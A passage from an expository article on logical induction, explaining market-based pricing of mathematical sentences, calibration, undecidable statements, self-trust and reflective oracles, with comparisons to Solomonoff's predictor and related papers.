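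Prices also stay accurate once the market has learned such a pattern. Suppose the difference between the limiting price of φₙ and pₙ tends to zero as n grows. Then the largest difference between pₙ and the price of φₙ on day n or any later day also tends to zero.

Sometimes no efficient program can list the limiting prices. Let φₙ be "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function with both inputs equal to n. The first three values of A(n) are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The price of each φₙ converges to 0 or 1, but presumably no efficient program can compute which.

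A result called preemptive learning covers these sequences. If every φₙ from some point on will reach a price of at least 10 cents on day n or later, then for large n its price on day n is already at least about 10 cents. Otherwise a trader could buy at, say, 6 cents and sell when the price reached 10. A matching result covers prices that are bound to fall. But preemptive learning does not show that 10 cents is the right price for these digits.

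### Digits that look random

The digits of π are fixed, so they can only be random in the sense that a reasoner with limited computing power cannot predict them. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues use weightings. A weighting gives each sentence φᵢ a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, such as 1 to select the sentence and 0 to skip it. The weights must add up to infinity, so the weighting never stops selecting sentences. An efficient program must produce the weights, which may depend continuously on market prices, as a trader's orders do.

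Now let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to the market, if for every such weighting

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true and no efficient method of selection, even one that uses the market's own prices, can find sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φₙ on day n then tends to p. For example, if the far digits of π are pseudorandom, with each digit appearing 10% of the time, the price of "this far digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The example needs far digits because a computer can find the nth digit of π in polynomial time, so a trader could know it by day n. A trader could not compute digit number A(n) by then, where A is a very fast-growing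 function.

To see why the price must approach 10 cents, suppose it is stuck at 7 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the digit is known, and then buys another. After 1,000 settled shares, it has spent $70 and about 100 of the shares have paid $1 each, so it has gained about $30, or 3 cents a share.

The trader must hold at most one unsettled share at a time. If it bought a share every day, it could hold 1,000 unsettled shares after 1,000 days, and in some plausible world all of them might be worthless. Its possible loss would be $70 and could keep growing. With one unsettled share, it risks only 7 cents beyond what it has already won or lost. Checking whether a digit is known may be slow, so the trader spends a limited number of steps on this each day. It treats the share as unsettled until the check succeeds, so a late answer only delays its next purchase.

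A run of 200 losing shares would still cost the trader $14. But the trader's purchases form a weighting of the kind in the definition, so by assumption the proportion of its shares that pay out tends to 10%. From some day on, that proportion stays above 9%, which leaves the trader at least 2 cents a share ahead on average. It makes only finitely many purchases before that day, so its losses are limited. If the price were stuck at 13 cents, a trader could make the same profit by selling.

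Provability induction is the special case where p is 1. If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, every weighting gives a frequency of exactly 1, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1 and its prices tend to $1. For refutable sentences, the frequency and the limiting price are both 0.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this approach to probability inductive, because a logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The paper pursues a deductive alternative, which would estimate a mathematical quantity from heuristic arguments about it. For a digit of π, that would mean finding a reason to expect each value from 0 to 9 equally often, whereas the logical inductor relies on which bets have made money.

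### Calibration and its exceptions

Logical inductors are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the sentences are true, but only in a limited sense. In an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory can decide, some may be priced at about 80 cents on their own day (day n for the nth sentence). If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

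Calibration is easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can give 80% to a few statements it is sure of, which raises the average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, called recurring unbiasedness. It concerns the average error in the market's prices,

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

for any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness. This average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. A weighting could, for example, select only the days when the price is above 50 cents. If the market consistently overpriced those sentences, a trader could profit by selling them.

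The average does not always converge. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of linked sentences, which contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences, and so on. Each sentence in a cluster is a claim that the same far digit of π is even, so they are all true or all false. If nobody can predict these digits, the right price for every sentence is 50 cents. Suppose the clusters alternate between true and false, and the market prices one new sentence a day.

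| Day | Cluster just finished | True sentences so far | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 true | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 10 false | 1 | 9% |
| 111 | 100 true | 101 | 91% |
| 1,111 | 1,000 false | 101 | 9% |

The market gives 50% to every sentence, yet its prices look badly calibrated on most days. During the 1,000-sentence cluster, the proportion of sentences so far that are true is between 40% and 60% only from day 169 to day 252. Reordering the true and false clusters would not help much, because each cluster, once complete, contains at least 90% of the sentences so far.

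Correcting for the links between sentences by using the probability of each one given the truth values of the earlier ones would add up exponentially many small errors. The first n − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values, and the probability of the nth sentence would have to be calculated from all of them.

The average error converges to zero if feedback is timely, meaning that a weighting selects sentences far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the market has to price the next. This holds even if the proportion of true sentences in the full sequence never settles. In the cluster example, such a weighting could select one sentence from each of a series of widely spaced clusters.

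The market's prices for the clusters can also be right even when its overall record looks bad. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the pseudorandomness theorem that considers only "patient" weightings. These can place only limited total weight on the sentences that come up while an earlier one is unsettled, so they cannot put most of their weight on one huge cluster. If the digits are unpredictable under such weightings, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 50 cents.

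*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) connects these results to earlier work by Kakade and Foster on calibration and to defensive forecasting, both of which use continuous tests. It also proves that a different predictor satisfies a weighted form of calibration on every sequence of observations. That predictor forecasts a sequence of zeros and ones and sees each one before forecasting the next, whereas a logical inductor may have to price thousands of linked sentences before the first is settled.

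### Relations between sentences

Provability induction ensures that the market assigns a high probability to the slow program outputting 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but it doesn't determine how to divide that probability among the three outputs. If the outputs follow a partial pattern, the right division may change as the market learns more. The prices of the three sentences, one for each output, should still add up to $1, since exactly one of them is true.

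Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens in a timely manner. On day n, the prices of "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to an amount that approaches $1 as n grows. Suppose the three prices were 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Once the database showed that exactly one of the statements was true, the trader would owe $1 in every plausible world, so it would make 20 cents without knowing the output. If the prices added up to less than $1, it would buy one share of each instead. Like the earlier traders, it can wait for one set of shares to settle before trading the next.

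This rules out the reasoner who prices two incompatible outputs at $1 each until someone runs the program, if it keeps making that mistake on later inputs. A logical inductor could still make the mistake on a single input, such as input 7.

The result extends to any linear inequality between truth values that holds throughout an efficiently computable sequence. Suppose a second program returns an error on input n only when the first program outputs 0. Then the price of "the first program outputs 0 on input n" eventually can't be much below the price of "the second program returns an error on input n". Or suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, exactly three of which are true in each group. For late enough groups, the seven prices add up to about $3, even if they don't distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. If the database then refutes one of the seven, the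 price of that sentence falls towards zero and the other six prices must add up to about $3.

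## Undecidable statements, self-reference and trust in later beliefs

A theory such as PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, so no proof ever corrects their prices. These prices still converge, and the criterion restricts the values they can converge to.

### Prices of undecidable sentences

Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence φ sank towards zero. A trader could spend up to 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on a second share below 25 cents, up to 12.5 cents on a third below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Because the theory never refutes φ, on every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1. With ten shares, the trader would be at least $9 ahead in that world, and its possible gain would grow without limit as it bought more. The trader would exploit the market, so the limiting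 price of φ must be above 0. Similarly, a trader that sells shares as the price nears $1 keeps the limiting price below 1.

Under Cromwell's rule, a principle named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, only logically true or false statements should have probability 1 or 0. Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor can break the rule on any given day, but its prices for undecidable sentences do not stay at 0 or 1.

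A theory may have infinitely many axioms, as the standard set theory ZFC does. If a market treated the axioms as independent and gave each a probability of 50%, the first ten together would get about 0.1% and the whole theory would get zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in the limit if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with Γ. In that case, there is some ε > 0 such that the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" is at least ε for every n.

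Their proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in these sentences, always for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars each, so it risks at most $1. If the prices fall towards zero, it can be $k ahead in a world where all the axioms hold. Each trader's gains are limited, but a combined trader can place half of trader 2's orders, a quarter of trader 8's, an eighth of trader 24's, and so on. It still risks at most $1, while these parts could gain $1, $2, $3 and so on without limit.

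A similar construction shows how far the limiting price of a sentence must stay from 0 and 1:

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

Here κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print φ, and C is a positive constant that does not depend on φ. The lower bound for a sentence whose shortest program is 20 bits long is 1,024 times the bound for one whose shortest program is 30 bits long. The theorem gives no value for C, so it does not give a numerical minimum price for any particular sentence.

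### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. It combines the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. The combined forecast, M, dominates each hypothesis in the mixture, meaning that the probability M gives to any string, however long, is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. M is uncomputable. It is also a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output.

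A logical inductor can make predictions of this kind if its language contains extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that don't appear in the theory's axioms. The string 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of the sentence for any string is at least a fixed fraction of the probability M assigns to that string. The limiting prices can therefore apply to observations as well as mathematics. The guarantee holds only for the limiting prices, not for those on any given day, and the limiting prices are uncomputable, like M.

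M does not dominate the limiting prices. Some infinite strings have one digit for every program, where the digit is 1 if the program outputs 1, 0 if it outputs 0, and either 0 or 1 otherwise. No computer can produce such a string. By the result about infinite sets of axioms, the limiting prices give these strings a positive total probability. M gives them zero, because otherwise a computer could produce one by repeatedly choosing the digit to which M gave more weight. For a similar reason, M gives zero probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of PA. Conditioning M on one more axiom of PA each day would therefore not be a reliable way to reason about arithmetic.

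### New axioms, impossible premises and old evidence

Conditional prices follow the usual definition:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ), capped at 1.

The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. If ψ is consistent with Γ, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom, so all the theorems about logical inductors apply to them. The result also covers adding one axiom a day, so someone could start with a logical inductor over pure logic and condition it on the axioms of PA.

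The theorem does not cover premises that the theory refutes, although mathematicians often reason from them. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. The proof of Fermat's last theorem showed that its negation implies a contradiction, from which anything follows. Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect sensible conditional prices before the proof enters the database, but they have no guarantee of this because the limiting price of the premise is zero. They add that the question matters for decision-making, since a deterministic agent comparing its options must consider what would follow if its program chose an action that it does not in fact choose.

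Garrabrant and colleagues also claim only limited success on the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Newton's equations did not fully account for Mercury's orbit. When Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, they counted the orbit as strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian could not do this, because it would have considered every hypothesis from the start and used the evidence as soon as it arrived. A logical inductor keeps finding new patterns in old data, but it does so by running through every efficient trading strategy, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

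### Universal claims

PA can prove that the slow program in the earlier example outputs 0, 1 or 2 on any particular input, but not that it does so on all inputs. The price of each individual case tends to $1, while the limiting price of the general claim stays below $1 however many cases the database confirms. In 1964, Gaifman proposed a condition that would rule this out:

P("ψ(x) for every x") = the limit of P("ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)") as n grows.

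Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can both satisfy this condition and be coherent in the limit. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that even a much weaker form of coherence leads to a conflict if the method must also avoid extreme probabilities for undecidable sentences.

Mercier and colleagues describe a related conflict in a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and includes the addition law and Gaifman's condition. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no such formula can do. The probabilities are therefore undefinable in arithmetic, which is a stronger limit than being uncomputable. A logical inductor's limiting prices can be defined in arithmetic because they are limits of a computable sequence,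 so they cannot fit this framework.

Mercier and colleagues also show that Gaifman's condition follows from the assumption that every model contains only the standard natural numbers. They drop this assumption and define probabilities by what a theory can prove. Some of the resulting probabilities are definable in arithmetic but not computable, as are the limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA.

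PA's proofs cannot rule out models with non-standard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. The general claim about the program could fail for one of these numbers. If arithmetic is only about the ordinary numbers, the claim is true, but a logical inductor can never become certain of it. If arithmetic is about anything that satisfies the axioms, some doubt is justified.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* proposes a different kind of bet for such sentences. A holder of "there is an x with property P" may exchange it for the claim that some number in a finite set of their choice has the property. A holder of "every x has property P" must accept in exchange the claim that every number in a finite set chosen by an opponent has the property. The exchanges continue until a checkable claim is left, which pays $1 if true.

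Checking a sentence over ever larger finite ranges would not reliably show whether it is true. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true in every range from 0 to t, because t is the largest number in that range. The paper proves that no computable payout rule can converge to the truth for every sentence with four alternating layers of "some" and "every". In the proposed game, a true sentence is valuable only to someone who can find good moves, so its price need not match anyone's probability that it is true.

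The paper's objection that logical induction ignores the relation between "P(3)" and "some x has property P" goes too far. If the theory contains the usual rules for "some" and "every", the first sentence implies the second, so the first sentence's limiting price can't be higher than the second's. Logical induction does lack the link from all the individual cases to the general claim. The paper makes a stronger objection that a logical inductor takes its theory as given, without a reason to believe it, although a logical inductor can assess some other theories.

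### Trust in consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA is consistent, the price on day n of the statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to $1 for any computable function f, even one that grows as fast as the Ackermann function. Each statement has a proof in PA that checks every possible proof up to that length. The statements stay short because they refer to f(n) without writing the number out. They therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and provability induction applies.

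If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to trust it in the same way, even though ZFC is the stronger theory. A reasoner who assumed that every theory was consistent until a contradiction turned up would also get these cases right, but could trust an inconsistent theory for a very long time. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n.

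"PA is consistent" is a claim about proofs of every length, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove it. PA does not refute it either, so the statement's limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion does not guarantee that this price is high.

The same gap appears for non-halting programs when PA cannot prove that they never halt. For any computable f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero as n grows, but for each fixed program, the price of "this program halts" converges to a positive limit.

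### Prices about prices

If Γ can describe computations, its language can also describe the market's own pricing program, in sentences such as "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". For an efficiently computable sequence of such descriptions, the price of the nth description on day n tends to $1 on days when it is true and to zero on days when it is false. The result does not cover days when the price of φₙ is within a small margin of 60 or 70 cents, although that margin may shrink to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property introspection.

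A trader can enforce it because its orders may depend on the current prices. If φₙ costs 65 cents and the sentence about its price costs only 40, the trader buys the sentence and waits for a proof, which will come from running the pricing program. The margin is needed because the trader's orders can't change abruptly at exactly 60 or 70 cents.

Introspection seems to lead to paradox, because a standard construction of Gödel's gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth $1, so traders want to buy. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, so they want to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents, and that for a threshold of p it tends to p.

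The continuity rule makes this possible. A trader might buy a full share at 79 cents, half a share at 79.5 and nothing at 80. At 79.99 cents, it would buy only a hundredth of a share, so if the price stayed there, the sentence would be true but the trader would make only about 0.2 cents. The market price can settle so close to 80 cents that such profits stay limited, even though the remaining difference decides whether the sentence is true. The calibration results still apply, so the proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. After day n, anyone who calculates that day's price precisely enough can tell whether χₙ was true.

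### Trust in later prices

To compare today's prices with later ones, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for any quantity X between 0 and 1 that the theory determines but the reasoner may not have calculated:

Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")] / n.

If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 40 cents and 20 cents, the expected value is their average, 0.6. Averaging keeps the result between 0 and 1 even when the prices are incoherent.

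Let f(n) be a later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. The price of φₙ on day n then approaches its expected price on day f(n):

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)") → 0.

Suppose φₙ costs 30 cents today, but its expected price on day f(n) is 50 cents. A trader can buy φₙ and sell, for 50 cents, a bundle of shares that pays out whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). By introspection, the two have nearly the same price on that day. The trader can then reverse both trades and keep about 20 cents, whether the price of φₙ has risen or fallen. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing sentences at 30 cents when their expected later price is 50 cents.

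The self-trust theorem concerns what a logical inductor would believe today if it learned its later price. Roughly, it states that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that tends to zero". If φ seems unlikely today, its probability given that its later price will be above 95 cents should still be at least about 95%.

This rough version fails for some self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so its conditional probability should be zero, not at least 50%. The exact theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold. Let A be a weight that is 0 when the later price is at most p, rises steadily above p, and reaches 1 at p + δₙ. The margin δₙ may shrink as n grows. Then

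Eₙ(A if φₙ is true, and 0 otherwise) ≳ p · Eₙ(A).

With a sharp threshold, A would be 1 whenever the later price was at least 50 cents, which happens with probability about one half. φₙ is false in all those cases, so the left side would be 0. The right side would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality would fail. With a gradual threshold, a later price of 50.001 cents counts for a thousandth if δₙ is one cent. The later price is so close to 50 cents that the expected value of A tends to zero, and so do both sides of the inequality. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still recognise that a paradoxical sentence would make one of them wrong.

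The theorem relates today's prices to later prices from the same market, so by itself it doesn't show that the later prices are accurate. The evidence for their accuracy comes from the results on calibration and learning. Like the other theorems, this one holds only eventually, so no one can use it to decide whether to trust tomorrow's price for one particular conjecture. It also doesn't extend to a different reasoner or to a modified version of the same one.

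### Reflective oracles

Solomonoff's predictor has trouble with self-reference because its hypotheses are all simpler to compute than the predictor itself, so it can't properly model a world that contains a copy of it. Adding a deterministic oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can, makes more hypotheses computable, but the best predictor for this larger set is again outside the set.

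*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* uses an oracle that can give random answers. A program can query the oracle about whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if that other program uses the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, but its answer may be random if they are equal. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always answered yes, or always answered no, would be wrong. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. Similarly, a logical inductor's price for a paradoxical sentence settles near the threshold in that sentence.

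With such an oracle, the best predictor is one of its own hypotheses, which also helps it learn partial patterns. Suppose every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before it and the others follow no computable rule. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this pattern. The new predictor competes against a hypothesis that predicts the repeated digits correctly and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others, so the predictor cannot keep missing the pattern.

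Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions and observations. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the world it is in. Including that world is hard when it contains other agents that are predicting this one, but the oracle makes it possible. An agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but an agent can decide to cooperate with an exact copy because it expects the copy to do the same.

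Reflective oracles avoid the problem that logical induction addresses. If a program is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, an agent with the oracle can learn which by asking it one question, so the agent would never be uncertain whether a distant digit of π is even. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but there is no general way to know when an answer has become reliable, whereas a logical inductor's daily prices are computable.
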